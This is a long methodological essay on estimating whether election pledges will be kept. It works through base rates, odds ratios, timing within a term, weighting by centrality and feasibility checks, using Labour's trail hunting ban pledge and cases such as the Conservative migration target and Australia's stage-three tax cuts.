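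The last factor is Labour's position at the election, which has a ratio of 0.75 because the party was in opposition in 2024 but had governed before. A probability of 86 percent means odds of 6.14. Multiplying by 0.75 gives odds of 4.61, or a probability of about 82 percent.

The p-value for this factor is 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A researcher might reasonably decline to claim a finding on that evidence, but a forecaster has to use some ratio. Ignoring the factor means using a ratio of exactly 1, and 0.75 fits the data better. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.53 to 1.07, which would put the chance that the trail hunting pledge is kept anywhere between 76 and 87 percent.

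The other versions of the model also give ratios below 1, with 0.81 for all governments after further controls and 0.63 for single-party governments alone. Using these ratios would give 83 and 79 percent, respectively. Neither ratio is statistically significant, and they don't independently confirm the result because they use many of the same pledges. It seems reasonable to apply the adjustment and describe the result as "a little over 80 percent", which doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

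The 82 percent estimate counts the opposition penalty twice to some extent, because the 86 percent figure already includes Margaret Thatcher's first government, which came from opposition in 1979. Labour's 1974 government might be a second case, depending on which of that year's two elections the researchers used. If the penalty already affected one or two of the five governments, and all five made equal numbers of pledges, the corrected estimate is 83 or 84 percent. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the ratio, so 82 percent is adequate as the starting estimate on election day.

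### Economic globalization

The 2017 model did not include countries' ties to the world economy. Schneider and Thomson added them in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, using an index that covers trade, investment and the rules on both. In their data the index runs from 40 to 91, with the United States of the 1970s and 1980s near the bottom and Ireland around 2000 near the top.

A rise of one standard deviation, about 12 points on the index, lowered the odds that a party would keep a pledge by 39 percent (an odds ratio of 0.61). With other factors at their averages, the predicted chance of fulfillment was 68 percent in a country one standard deviation below the mean and 48 percent in a country one above it. Those percentages imply an odds ratio nearer 0.66 per standard deviation, so the size of the effect is best treated as approximate. The effect remained when the researchers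 compared governments only within the same country.

International ties may make pledges harder to keep for three reasons. Treaties may forbid what a party has promised, internationally active companies may lobby against it or threaten to leave, and a shock from abroad may make the promise unaffordable. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" assuming that the growth of the 1980s would continue, and broke the promise after the recession of 1990 increased the deficit. The statistical evidence is stronger for the first two reasons than for the third, since a separate index of economic uncertainty had no significant effect.

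Schneider and Thomson found that globalization reduced the odds that parties kept pledges to expand government programs, as well as a mixed group of pledges that mainly involve changes to rules. It had no discernible effect on whether they kept pledges to cut taxes or programs. Parties don't seem to compensate by promising less. Those in more globalized countries made about as many pledges as others, and slightly more pledges to expand programs.

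The effect was also weaker for parties further to the right, and not significant for the most right-wing programs in the data. Those include the British Conservative programs of 1983, 1987 and 1992, which means that three of the five governments behind the 86 percent may have been unusually well protected. The British rate could therefore be too high for a pledge such as stronger employment rights in today's more open economy. (Whether a checker should take a party's ideology into account is a separate question about fairness.)

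A ban on trail hunting would belong to the mixed group, because it changes a rule. The checker should not apply the ratio of 0.61 to this pledge, which would lower the estimate from 82 to 74 percent, assuming a rise of one standard deviation since the older British governments. The proposed causes of the effect hardly apply to a ban, because the opposition is mostly domestic, no multinational company is likely to leave Britain over it, and it needs little public money. The average effect across thousands of pledges is therefore weak evidence about this one.

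### Policy area, complexity and shared powers

Praprotnik reports in *The Fulfilment of Election Pledges in Austria* that foreign policy had the highest fulfillment rate, 73 percent, and reform of political institutions the lowest, 32 percent. The rate was 67 percent for the economy, 52 for the environment, 51 for social policy, 42 for both immigration and the budget, and 41 for education.

The odds of fulfillment for foreign policy pledges were almost six times those for institutional reform pledges, a bigger gap than any in the table of odds ratios. But these are raw rates, not adjusted for other differences between the pledges. Many foreign policy pledges may promise to continue something, such as Austria's neutrality, and status quo pledges are easy to keep. A checker could use the Austrian rates for an Austrian pledge, but it shouldn't apply them to a British one.

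A coalition agreement gives the checker early evidence about a pledge. A pledge left out of the agreement is less likely to be kept, but it may still be. On average, Austrian coalition agreements at least partly included 51 percent of the governing parties' pledges. For the government that Christian Stocker formed in 2025, the share was 45 percent, with 27 percent fully included. According to Praprotnik, Austrian governing parties have at least partly fulfilled 55 percent of their pledges on average. If both averages cover the same governments, the parties must have at least partly fulfilled some pledges that were not in an agreement.

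Praprotnik also found that Austrian parties were more likely to keep a pledge when the national government had sole power over the subject. The Polimeter team similarly concluded in *Policy Options* that promises are less likely to be kept when they depend on the provinces or, in defense, on allies.

This is compatible with the finding that federalism has no significant effect, because that finding compares whole countries, and a federal government makes many promises it can carry out alone. To forecast whether a pledge will be kept, the checker should identify who has the power to deliver it, and not apply a penalty to every pledge in a federal country.

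Complexity affects the two common measures of fulfillment differently. A promise with many parts is less likely to be fully kept, but it may have a good chance of being at least partly kept, since keeping any one part might be enough.

The trail hunting pledge promises a single action, and Westminster can legislate for both England and Wales, so neither complexity nor shared powers makes the pledge less likely to be kept. ShootingUK reported that ministers also declined in June 2026 to commit to wider reform of the Hunting Act, so they have not tied the ban to a larger, more difficult project.

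### Time within the term

The 82 percent is an estimate for election day, and Labour's pledge was still open more than two years later. Duval (2018), in *Les promesses électorales*, found that governments tended to fulfill pledges early in their terms rather than save popular measures for the year before an election, when voters will remember them. The thesis includes joint work with François Pétry, and the two recorded the date on which seven Canadian federal governments and six Quebec governments at least partly fulfilled each pledge.

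| | Canada, 1993–2015 | Quebec, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All pledges | 828 | 603 |
| At least partly fulfilled in year 1 | 286 | 151 |
| In year 2 | 165 | 124 |
| In year 3 | 86 | 62 |
| Later | 28 | 25 |
| Not fulfilled | 263 | 241 |

In Canada, 80 percent of the pledges that governments eventually kept were complete within two years. Governments later kept 114 of the 377 pledges still open at that point, or 30 percent. In Quebec, governments kept 87 of 328 such pledges, or 27 percent.

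Duval and Pétry suggest that governments lose capacity over their term. New problems take up attention, the economy changes, and groups within the party make new demands. Governments probably also deal with the easy pledges first, leaving the hard ones for later. In that case, some of the decline in fulfillment occurs because the remaining pledges are harder, and a government two years into its term could still fulfill an easy one quickly.

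The odds ratio of 1.44 for each extra year in office is based on the assumption that every year has the same effect. But in Canada, Duval and Pétry found that lasting longer made only a marginal difference once a government had been in office for about 20 months.

To update the estimate for trail hunting, the checker needs to know how quickly British governments keep their pledges. If they follow the Canadian pattern, 80 percent of the pledges they eventually keep are kept by mid-term. Of 100 pledges with an 82 percent chance on election day, the government would then keep about 66 by mid-term and 16 afterward, and would never keep the other 18. At mid-term, about 34 pledges would still be open and the government would go on to keep 16 of them, so an open pledge would have about a 48 percent chance of being kept.

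The general formula is:

P(kept later, given still open) = p(1 − F)/(1 − pF)

Here p is the estimate on election day and F is the share of eventual successes that are complete by now. With p at 82 percent, the result depends heavily on F:

| Assumed share complete by mid-term (F) | Chance for a pledge still open |
|---|---|
| 50% (a steady pace) | 69% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% (Canada's first two years) | 48% |

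The Canadian share is probably too high for this pledge. Several of the Canadian governments fell early and had no third or fourth year to keep pledges, so successes look more concentrated at the start than they would be in a full term. The kind of pledge also matters. Duval and Pétry counted a spending pledge as kept on the day the budget passed, and a pledge that needed a law as kept on the day the law received assent. A ban needs a consultation, a bill and votes in both houses of Parliament, which normally takes longer than adding a line to a budget.

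If we assume that 60 percent of comparable British pledges are complete by mid-term, the estimate is 65 percent. No British data support that assumption, so the checker should state it and give a range of roughly 50 to 65 percent.

This range is for an average pledge still open at mid-term, including pledges the government has quietly abandoned. The trail hunting pledge has a better chance than the abandoned ones, since ShootingUK reported in mid-October 2026 that officials were still analyzing the consultation responses. But its chances will shrink if nothing more happens. By the end of their third year, the Canadian governments had completed 95 percent of the pledges they would ever keep. If the same share applied to British governments with a year left in their term, a pledge still open then would have only about a 19 percent chance of being kept.

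## When a base rate does not fit the pledge

Every estimate for the trail hunting pledge so far starts from a base rate of 86 percent, the share of pledges that British governing parties at least partly fulfilled between 1974 and 1997. That rate could be wrong for this pledge in several ways, and if it is, the adjusted estimates are unreliable too.

### Why quote a base rate at all

*Do politicians keep their promises?* (The Week, 2019), by the political scientist Fraser McMillan, makes a good case for using the pledge counts. McMillan attributes the popular belief that politicians break their promises to negativity bias: people react more strongly to bad news, so they remember broken pledges better than kept ones. Someone who predicted that every pledge in the five British programs would fail would have been wrong 494 times out of 575. Few users know this, and a claim-checker can tell them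 in a sentence.

A base rate also gives a checker a way to test its guesses. Suppose a checker reads about the delayed consultation and the Countryside Alliance's campaign, and guesses that the chance of a ban is about 20 percent. The estimate for an average pledge still open at mid-term was 50 to 65 percent. To lower that to 20 percent, the news would have to cut the odds at least fourfold, a larger effect than that of any condition in the model by Thomson and colleagues. The checker may have evidence that strong, but starting from the base rate requires it to present that evidence. If two checkers start from the same rate and reach very different estimates, they can at least find the step where they disagreed.

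A claim-checker needs a very good reason to ignore the base rate altogether, but it still has to determine what the rate measures and how far it applies to the pledge.

### Four pledges out of 258

Pledge counts normally give every pledge the same weight. In their 2017 program, the Conservatives promised to leave the European Union and to give every school a single point of contact with mental health services, and these would count equally even though few voters would call them equally important.

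Mellon (2021), in *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, measured the difference with a conjoint experiment, a survey method that infers how much each item matters from the choices people make between combinations of items. The aim was to measure each pledge's centrality, meaning how important voters think it is to what the party offers. The researchers then used centrality to weight the pledges:

weighted rate = total weight of the kept pledges / total weight of all pledges

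Cowley reports in *The Professor Will See You Now* that Theresa May's government carried out 69 percent of its 258 pledges when all count equally, but only 48 percent when they are weighted by centrality. Cowley does not separate fully from partly kept pledges. Weighting increased the importance of EU promises sevenfold and immigration promises sixfold, and more than halved that of miscellaneous administrative promises.

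The lower, weighted rate may be more relevant to a claim-checker. If users ask about pledges in proportion to their centrality, this rate is the share of their questions to which the answer is "kept". For example, hardly anyone would ask a chatbot about the promise May's government kept to make maps of school buildings available to parents.

However, nearly all of the 21-point drop comes from four pledges: to leave the EU, the single market and the customs union, and to cut annual net immigration below 100,000. Together they made up almost 30 percent of the weight, and the government had carried out none of them when the parliament ended. It kept about 178 of the other 254 pledges, or 70 percent. By weight, it kept 48 of the remaining 70 points, or about 69 percent, so weighting barely changes the rate for these pledges. The same pattern appears among the ten most central pledges, of which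 the government carried out four, all ranked fifth or lower.

Three of the four pledges were also parts of one policy, Brexit, and they failed together. Britain left the EU in January 2020, weeks after the next election, and left the single market and the customs union at the end of that year. If all three exits had happened before the parliament ended, and the four pledges had equal weights, the weighted rate would have been about 70 percent and the gap would have disappeared. Because the correction depends so heavily on the timing of a single policy, we can't determine its size from one program.

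There is better evidence that prominent pledges do somewhat worse than others. In *Weighting Pledge Fulfilment*, Dufresne, Fortier-Chouinard and colleagues weighted the Canadian Liberals' 2021 pledges by the attention they received in parliament, the news media, lobbyists' requests and public opinion surveys. This also lowered the overall score. The first three measures tended to agree, but public opinion diverged from them, so voters may not consider a pledge central even if it dominates the news.

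Both of these governments lacked a parliamentary majority, which may make contested pledges especially hard to keep. But a similar pattern appeared under Boris Johnson, who had a large majority. The Institute for Government's *Half of Conservative manifesto pledges yet to be delivered* (2021) found that his government had completed, or was on track to complete, 137 of 287 pledges. It described many of these as "easy wins" and said that many of the completed pledges involved spending money, conducting reviews or not doing something.

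Subtracting 21 points from the British rate would lower it from 86 to 65 percent. A checker shouldn't do this for trail hunting, which most voters probably didn't see as central to Labour's offer. For a flagship pledge, it should warn the user that the ordinary rate may be too high, and favor the lower end of its range.

### What a sixth British government might do

The textbook 95 percent interval for the British rate is:

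0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 575)

This gives a range of roughly 83 to 89 percent, which is too narrow because pledges by the same government tend to succeed or fail together. During the pandemic, for example, health service delays made it harder for Johnson's government to improve cancer survival, and court backlogs made it harder to deal quickly with knife crime.

Pledges can also conflict. Norris notes in *Manifestos still matter even though their promises aren't being delivered* that May's government kept its promises to increase the schools budget and not to raise VAT, a sales tax, though these were inconsistent with its promise to balance the budget by 2025.

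Thomson and colleagues deal with this problem by clustering the standard errors in their statistical model by program, which allows for the possibility that pledges in the same program tend to be fulfilled or broken together. Their 7,059 pledges come from only 76 programs, about 93 in each. If fulfillment rates typically vary by 16 points between programs, the margin of error for the average rate is about three times what it would be for 7,059 independent pledges. The published significance tests account for this clustering, but a checker that calculates its own interval from 494 out of 575 does not.

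The British programs in the Project's data had rates between 78 and 92 percent. If all five governments had made about 115 pledges each and had the same underlying chance of keeping them, luck alone would typically have produced a range of only seven or eight points. So the governments probably did differ. A range of 14 points among five programs suggests a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of about six points. The 95 percent range for a sixth government is then:

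86 ± 2.78 × 6 × √(1 + 1/5)

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five programs are too few to measure the spread well. The 1/5 allows for uncertainty about the average. The resulting range is 68 to 100 percent, which is 86 plus or minus 18 points, capped at 100.

Another estimate of the spread comes from Mellon's abstract, which equates the 21-point drop with 1.3 standard deviations of the completion rates in comparative studies. That makes one standard deviation about 16 points. An earlier version of the study, by Mellon, Prosser and colleagues (2019), equated 21 points with two standard deviations, or about 10.5 points each, so the spread is uncertain. The table shows what these estimates would mean for Labour, whose 2024 manifesto contained nearly 300 pledges that looked measurable.

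| Basis for the range | Likely fulfillment rate | Pledges at least partly kept, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 575 independent pledges | 83–89% | 249–267 |
| Spread among five British programs | 68–100% | 204–300 |
| Standard deviation of 10.5 points | 65–100% | 195–300 |
| Standard deviation of 16 points | 55–100% | 165–300 |

The last row is probably too wide for a British majority government, because comparative studies also include coalitions in other countries. The first row is certainly too narrow, because it estimates the average for the earlier governments and leaves out how much a new one may differ from them. May's government, at 69 percent, was 14 points below the bottom of that range, though it lacked a majority and lasted only two and a half years.

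The wider range has less effect on the forecast for a single pledge. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that Labour will match the earlier governments' rate of 86 percent and a one-third chance that it will match May's rate of 69 percent. The election-day chance for an average pledge is then 0.67 × 86 + 0.33 × 69, or about 80 percent. But if Labour matches May's rate, the checker's forecasts will have been too high for dozens of pledges at once.

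### The reference class problem

Nothing in a pledge determines which of its possible reference classes is the right one. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A narrower class matches the pledge better but contains fewer cases. Suppose a checker found four earlier British pledges to ban a field sport, and governments had kept two of them. The rate would be 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 7 to 93 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

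Even a single program can produce very different rates, depending on what is counted. These four all describe the Conservatives' 2017 program:

| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, reported by Cowley | 258 pledges | 69% carried out |
| Centrality weights, reported by Cowley | The same 258 pledges | 48% carried out |
| Norris | 39 key commitments | About a third implemented or on track |
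| Policy Tracker, a volunteer project | Pledges, including more subjective statements | 29% fulfilled, 55% in progress |

The Week reports the Policy Tracker result. A Conservative could quote the first row and an opponent the last without lying. A claim-checker could be just as selective, so it should choose the group before it looks up the rate. If another reasonable choice of group gives a very different answer, it should report both to the user.

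Recent British governments are not obviously a better match for the Labour government elected in 2024 than the older ones behind the 86 percent figure. Norris attributes the poor recent record mainly to hung parliaments, frequent elections and Brexit. David Cameron left office just over a year after publishing his 2015 manifesto, and Theresa May had to drop a change to pensions to win the support of a small Northern Irish party. Labour has a majority and faces no comparable crisis over leaving the EU. The recent record is still a reason to expect somewhat less than 86 percent.

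### What "at least partly" leaves in

The 86 percent includes every British pledge that a government kept only in part. If ministers banned trail hunting but exempted some hunts, a pledge researcher would probably rate the promise partly fulfilled and count it as a success, but many campaigners would call it broken.

Thomson and colleagues do not give a British rate for fully kept pledges. Applying the proportions from Justin Trudeau's governments to Britain would give 62 percent using his first and 50 percent using his last. The gap between the rates for fully kept and at least partly kept pledges may be smaller for simple bans, which are harder to partly fulfill than spending targets, but nobody has measured it.

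The rate of about 60 percent for all twelve countries has the same limitation, and its data end in the 2010s. The claim "governments keep 60 percent of their promises" is therefore too broad, even if the checker adds "at least partly".

### Would it have happened anyway?

If the government bans trail hunting, Labour will have kept its pledge, but that won't prove that the pledge caused the ban. According to Cowley, Richard Rose's 1980 book *Do Parties Make a Difference?* found that parties carry out most of their manifestos, yet a change of governing party has only a limited effect on the direction of policy. Both can be true because manifestos cover a small part of what governments do. Governments inherit most policies or would have pursued them anyway, which helps explain why even opposition parties see many of their pledges fulfilled.

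Sometimes we can see that a pledge changed what a government did. In 2017 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, planned to raise national insurance, a payroll tax, for self-employed people. Norris reports that Hammond dropped the plan after fears that breaking a promise on tax would damage his party's reputation. For most fulfilled pledges there is no such evidence. Labour had already banned hunting with dogs in 2004, and might have moved against trail hunting even if its 2024 manifesto had not mentioned it.

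The base rate remains just as useful for forecasting, because a pledge can help predict a law without causing it. But a checker that has found only a pledge and a matching law should not claim that the pledge led to the law.

### Do parties promise only what they can deliver?

A skeptic might accept the pledge counts and still be unimpressed, because parties may foresee which promises will be difficult and leave them out. A high fulfillment rate would then show only that parties made easy promises.

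Thomson and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that parties fully adjust their pledges to the obstacles ahead. Fulfillment rates differ considerably between conditions, but they would be about the same if parties that expected to govern in a coalition or a weak economy promised correspondingly less. Small parties have little chance of governing alone, yet their programs are no more modest than those of large parties. They set out what they would do if it were up to them. Parties also sometimes have good reasons to promise what they probably can't deliver, as the Republicans did when they pledged a constitutional amendment on abortion.

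This is strong evidence against complete tailoring, but it doesn't rule out partial tailoring. Parties that had never governed kept fewer of their pledges than incumbents did. Thomson and colleagues suggest that such parties may make harder promises because they don't expect to have to carry them out. If so, parties that do expect to govern may be making slightly easier ones. With partial tailoring, the model would underestimate the effect of obstacles such as coalitions, because parties would already have dropped some of the pledges most likely to fail.

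Parties can also protect themselves by making a difficult promise vague, which Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson call strategic ambiguity. Thomson and Schneider found that election programs are noticeably vaguer in highly globalized countries, and their experiments suggest that breaking a vague pledge loses a party less support than breaking a precise one. Base rates exclude promises that are too vague to meet the definition of a pledge.

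Suppose a party has 60 easy plans and 40 hard ones. In office it carries out 90 percent of the easy plans and 40 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 70 out of 100. If it had described half of the hard plans too vaguely to test, researchers would have counted only 80 pledges. The party would have kept 54 easy ones and eight hard ones, raising its measured rate to 78 percent with no change in what it did.

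We don't know how large this effect is in real programs, but it means the base rate applies best to promises that a party chose to word precisely. If an interviewer pressures a minister into naming a figure that the party had avoided, the checker should treat the usual rate as optimistic.

### A party's record and a politician's honesty

Users often want to know whether a politician is lying, but an 86 percent fulfillment rate for British politicians measures how often they keep pledges, not how often they mean them. An honest minister can lose a vote in parliament, and luck can fulfill a pledge that was made cynically. The politician responsible for the pledge may also have changed since it was made. Andy Burnham inherited the trail hunting pledge from a manifesto published under Keir Starmer, so what he does about it will be weak evidence of whether Starmer meant it.

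A broken promise is some evidence of dishonesty, but it is weaker evidence when there were more obstacles to keeping it. Suppose, for illustration, that one politician in five is insincere. Under a single-party government, sincere politicians keep 85 percent of their promises and insincere ones keep 60 percent, because some promised things happen anyway. If a politician breaks a promise, the chance that he or she was insincere rises from 20 to 40 percent. In a coalition, where sincere politicians might keep 60 percent and insincere ones 45 percent, it rises only to about 26 percent.

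Voters seem to make a similar allowance. Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues (2025), in *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*, found that people were more accepting of an unfulfilled pledge when characteristics of the party or coalition had made it harder to fulfill, whatever they thought of the pledge. That seems to conflict with the American experiment in which voters punished a promise-breaker despite international constraints. The difference may be that voters expect politicians to anticipate international constraints before promising anything, whereas a party can't know before the election exactly which partners it will need.

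The table gives an overstated sentence for each of these errors, with a repair.

| Error | Overstated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Treating pledges as equal | "British governments deliver 86 percent of what matters to voters." | "They at least partly kept 86 percent of their pledges, with minor ones counted the same as major ones." |
| False precision | "Labour will keep between 83 and 89 percent of its pledges." | "Earlier governments averaged 86 percent, but a new one could fall below 70." |
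| Relying on one reference class | "The base rate for this pledge is 86 percent." | "The rate for British governing parties is 86 percent from election day, but pledges still open at mid-term do worse." |
| Reading "at least partly" as "fully" | "British governments did exactly what they promised 86 percent of the time." | "They kept 86 percent of their pledges at least in part." |
| Stretching old data | "Governments keep about 60 percent of their promises." | "In twelve Western democracies between the 1970s and 2010s, governing parties at least partly kept about 60 percent." |
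| Assuming a cause | "The manifesto brought about the ban." | "Labour promised a ban, and Parliament later passed one." |
| Assuming tailoring | "Parties promise only what they know they can deliver." | "Parties make some pledges despite clear obstacles, though they may word other risky promises vaguely." |
| Judging honesty | "There is an 86 percent chance that Burnham means it." | "British governments have kept most of their pledges at least in part, whatever their leaders intended." |

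### Widen, replace or withhold

A checker should widen the range around a base rate when the pledge belongs to the group but the group is a weak guide. The group is a weak guide if the data cover only a few governments or are decades old, or if the pledge is far more prominent than most. The width should reflect how much fulfillment rates vary between governments, not the number of pledges.

A claim-checker should replace the base rate when another group of pledges better matches the current pledge on something that affects fulfillment, such as the type of government or the time left in the term. The new group should cover several complete terms and be rated with the same verdicts. Two or three old pledges are too few, even if they closely resemble the current pledge.

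An automated checker should withhold the base rate when the statement isn't a testable pledge, when the only available count covers selected promises or an unfinished term, or when the user is asking about motives or causes. For example, Full Fact reports a dispute over whether Labour kept its promise not to increase national insurance for "working people", because the government raised it for employers. A percentage would hide this kind of dispute unless the checker had first settled what the promise means.

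The pledge to ban trail hunting is testable, so the checker doesn't need to withhold the rate. But the pledge was still open at mid-term, so the checker should replace 86 percent with the estimate of 50 to 65 percent. That range allows for uncertainty about how quickly governments keep their pledges, but assumes that the chance of a ban was exactly 82 percent on election day. If that chance could have been anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, the range widens to 32 to 78 percent, and only evidence about this pledge can narrow it.

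## Checking the obstacles to a particular pledge

To narrow the 32 to 78 percent range for the trail hunting ban, a claim-checker needs to find out what could stop the government from passing it. The checks below are ordered to save work. A government that lacks the legal power to act must first obtain it, which changes whose votes it needs and how long keeping the pledge will take.

| Check | Evidence that counts | A sentence it supports |
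|---|---|---|
| Who has the legal power? | Constitutions, laws, treaties, the responsible ministry's legal view | "This requires an act of Parliament." |
| Whose votes does the government need? | Seat totals, voting rules, past votes on the issue | "The government can pass this without other parties." |
| What does it cost, and who has costed it? | A published estimate with an author, a date and a period | "The budget office costed this at $2 billion a year." |
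| How long does it take? | Legislative programs, official timetables, the time similar measures took | "The government has not scheduled a bill." |
| What lies outside the government's control? | The people, courts, markets or foreign governments that affect the result | "The result also depends on how many people emigrate." |

A user can look up what each of these sentences states, and none of them predicts what the government will do. A politician's assurance supports much less. If a party leader calls a pledge "fully funded", the checker can report the remark but still has to look for the estimate.

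A government with a majority can still fail to pass a bill. With a majority of 20, it loses if 11 of its own members vote with a united opposition, and a second chamber may be able to delay or block the bill. The cost check also needs care, because a ban that costs the treasury almost nothing can still be expensive for the businesses it closes.

### Who costs election programs

The best evidence of a pledge's cost is an estimate from a body the party doesn't control. In the Netherlands, the CPB, the government's economic research bureau, has analyzed party programs since 1986, including for the October 2025 election. Parties give it detailed lists of measures, and it estimates their effects on the budget, the economy and household incomes, using the same assumptions for every party. Taking part is voluntary, so some programs have no CPB estimate. The Party for Freedom, which won the 2023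 election, did not take part that year.

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the cost of individual proposals instead of whole platforms. Before an election, parties can request estimates in confidence and decide which ones to release. In 2025 the main parties' platforms mixed the officer's estimates with the parties' own, so a checker has to find out who produced each number.

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office also costs proposals on request. After each general election, including the one in May 2025, it publishes a report on what the main parties' commitments would have cost in total. The report comes too late for voters but is useful to anyone who later assesses the winner's pledges.

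No official body costs opposition programs in Britain, because the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, examines only government policy. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, does part of this work. In 2024 it examined the parties' own figures rather than fully costing each manifesto, and warned that Labour and the Conservatives were both avoiding the hard choices on tax and spending that the next government would face.

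A costing estimates how a measure would affect the budget if the government carried it out. It doesn't test whether parliament would pass the measure, whether the civil service could find the staff, or whether the party will still want it in three years. It also depends on an economic forecast that may be wrong. A checker can therefore cite the CPB's estimate that a measure would cost €3 billion a year, but can't present it as a finding that the party can deliver the measure.

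A pledge may lack a costing because the party avoided scrutiny, or because it would cost the government so little that nobody needed an estimate. The table of costs in Labour's 2024 manifesto left out the trail hunting ban, probably because the ban would cost so little.

### The Conservatives' net migration target

In 2010 the British Conservatives promised to cut net migration from hundreds of thousands a year to tens of thousands. Schneider and Thomson found that globalization makes pledges harder to keep, and they chose this promise as a typical case of how that happens.

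Net migration is the number of people who move to a country minus the number who leave. The British government could limit visas for people from outside the European Union, but it could not limit arrivals from the rest of the EU, whose citizens had a right to live and work in Britain. It also had no control over how many British citizens emigrated.

Suppose 70,000 more EU citizens arrive than leave in a year, and 40,000 more British citizens leave than return. The government then meets the target if net migration from the rest of the world stays below 70,000, because 70,000 + 70,000 − 40,000 = 100,000. If the EU figure rises to 180,000, the limit for the rest of the world falls to minus 40,000, so more non-EU citizens would have to leave than arrive. The two EU figures are close to the official estimates for 2010 and 2015. Net migration from outside the EU was about 200,000 in 2010, so even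 with the lower EU figure, meeting the target required a cut of about two-thirds.

The Conservatives took office in a coalition with the Liberal Democrats and tightened the rules for workers and students from outside the EU. Net migration fell for a time, but by 2015 it was above 300,000, according to figures published at the time. All three mechanisms Schneider and Thomson describe were present. EU law protected free movement, employers who wanted foreign workers lobbied against tighter limits, and the economic crisis in southern Europe led more people to look for work in Britain.

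A careful checker could have known about the first two obstacles on election day in May 2010, because the treaties were public and employers had made their views clear. The checker could also have known that forecasts of EU migration were unreliable, because far more people had come from Poland and the other countries that joined the EU in 2004 than the government had expected. The checker could not have known how many people would come from southern Europe, although Greece had agreed to its first bailout four days before the vote.

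The checker could therefore have written: "The government can limit migration from outside the EU but not from within it, so it can meet this target only if net migration from the EU stays low." This would have been useful to voters and would have required no prediction about the economy.

A checker that wrote "they can meet the target *if* Britain leaves the EU", instead of "only if", would have treated a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Britain removed the legal obstacle when it ended free movement at the end of 2020, but net migration then passed 900,000 in the year to June 2023. By then the Conservatives had dropped the target, and the government, which now controlled nearly all visas, had chosen rules that let in many more workers and students.

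Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to "reduce net migration" but gave no figure. Any fall from the level at the election would satisfy that pledge, so the checker should not apply its judgment of the Conservative target to it just because both concern net migration. Full Fact rated the Labour pledge "appears on track" on 1 December 2026.

### Australia's stage-three tax cuts

The Australian Labor Party went into the May 2022 election pledging to keep tax cuts that the previous government had already made law. The third stage, due in July 2024, would mainly benefit people with higher incomes.

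On election day, this pledge would have passed nearly every check. Parliament had already approved the cuts and the law set their starting date, so a Labor government could keep the pledge by leaving the law unchanged. No foreign government or court was blocking the cuts. They would cost well over A$100 billion in the first decade, but the official budget forecasts already allowed for that.

After the election, inflation rose and the central bank repeatedly increased interest rates. Many Australians have variable-rate mortgages, so their monthly payments went up quickly. In January 2024 the government announced that it would redistribute the third stage of the tax cuts. Higher earners would get roughly half the cut they had expected, and the money saved would pay for larger cuts for people on low and middle incomes. Parliament passed the change the following month.

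Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued that the effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had lasted longer than anyone expected in 2022, and that a responsible government changes its policy when the economy changes. The opposition and some journalists treated the decision as evidence that Labor was incompetent or could not be trusted.

Albanese's defense is partly right. Nobody could have known in May 2022 how high mortgage payments would go. But Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, inflation was already above 5 percent, and the central bank had just raised interest rates for the first time in more than a decade. A checker could have reported all of this on election day, and also that Labor had argued against the third stage in 2019 before accepting it.

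None of these facts made the pledge impossible to keep, even in 2024. The government had to pass a new law to break it, and could have kept it by doing nothing. The Conservatives missed their migration target partly because they lacked the power to meet it, whereas Labor had the power but came to prefer another policy. Voters can learn from a feasibility judgment that a party may lack the power to keep a pledge, but it is a poor guide to whether the party will change its mind. At most, a checker could have written that the tax cuts were already law and needed no further vote, but that they were expensive and the next parliament could change them.

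### Four grades of feasibility

After the five checks, the checker can put the pledge in one of four grades.

"Impossible" applies when nothing the government could do during its term would produce the promised result. A pledge to have a new nuclear power station running on an empty site within a year is impossible. This grade should be rare. Most legal barriers don't qualify, because somebody usually has the power to change the law.

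The Republican promise of a constitutional amendment banning abortion fits the label "possible only if a named condition changes". An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. The checker should state those numbers, because a user can't tell from "unrealistic in the current climate" what would have to change.

"Possible but costly" means the government has the power and the votes but would have to give up something substantial. The stage-three tax cuts were in this category on election day. People outside government can also bear losses, and the checker should specify who would bear them and who estimated them.

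"No obstacle found" means that the checker looked for a legal, political, financial or practical barrier and did not find one. It may have missed one, or one may appear later. Even if the search was perfect, the government still has to want the result enough to put it ahead of other priorities.

The British promise to ban imports of hunting trophies, such as the heads and skins of lions, shows how long a pledge can remain in this position. Boris Johnson's government consulted the public and received over 44,000 responses. It then promised a ban "as soon as parliamentary time allows", according to its consultation page, *Hunting trophies*. The Conservative MP John Whittingdale writes that the ban was a manifesto commitment and that over 85 percent of responses supported further action. He adds that a bill with full government support passed the House of Commons in March 2023. The bill then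 stalled at committee stage in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber.

That was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills get little debating time, so opponents can defeat them by talking until it runs out. The government could have introduced its own bill and given it more time, but did not.

Labour also promised a trophy ban in its 2024 manifesto. In November 2025, five years after the consultation, a minister told MPs that a timetable would follow once the government had planned future sessions of Parliament, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. A year later the environment department, Defra, was still promising to act when parliamentary time allowed, according to ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy ban timing* (2026). The ban had a parliamentary majority and broad public support throughout, and two parties had promised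 it. A checker that predicted the ban was likely to happen soon because it found no obstacle would have been wrong every year.

### Trail hunting in December 2026

The legal check for the trail hunting pledge is straightforward, because Westminster can pass the necessary act for England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland make their own laws on hunting, so what happens there doesn't count toward the pledge.

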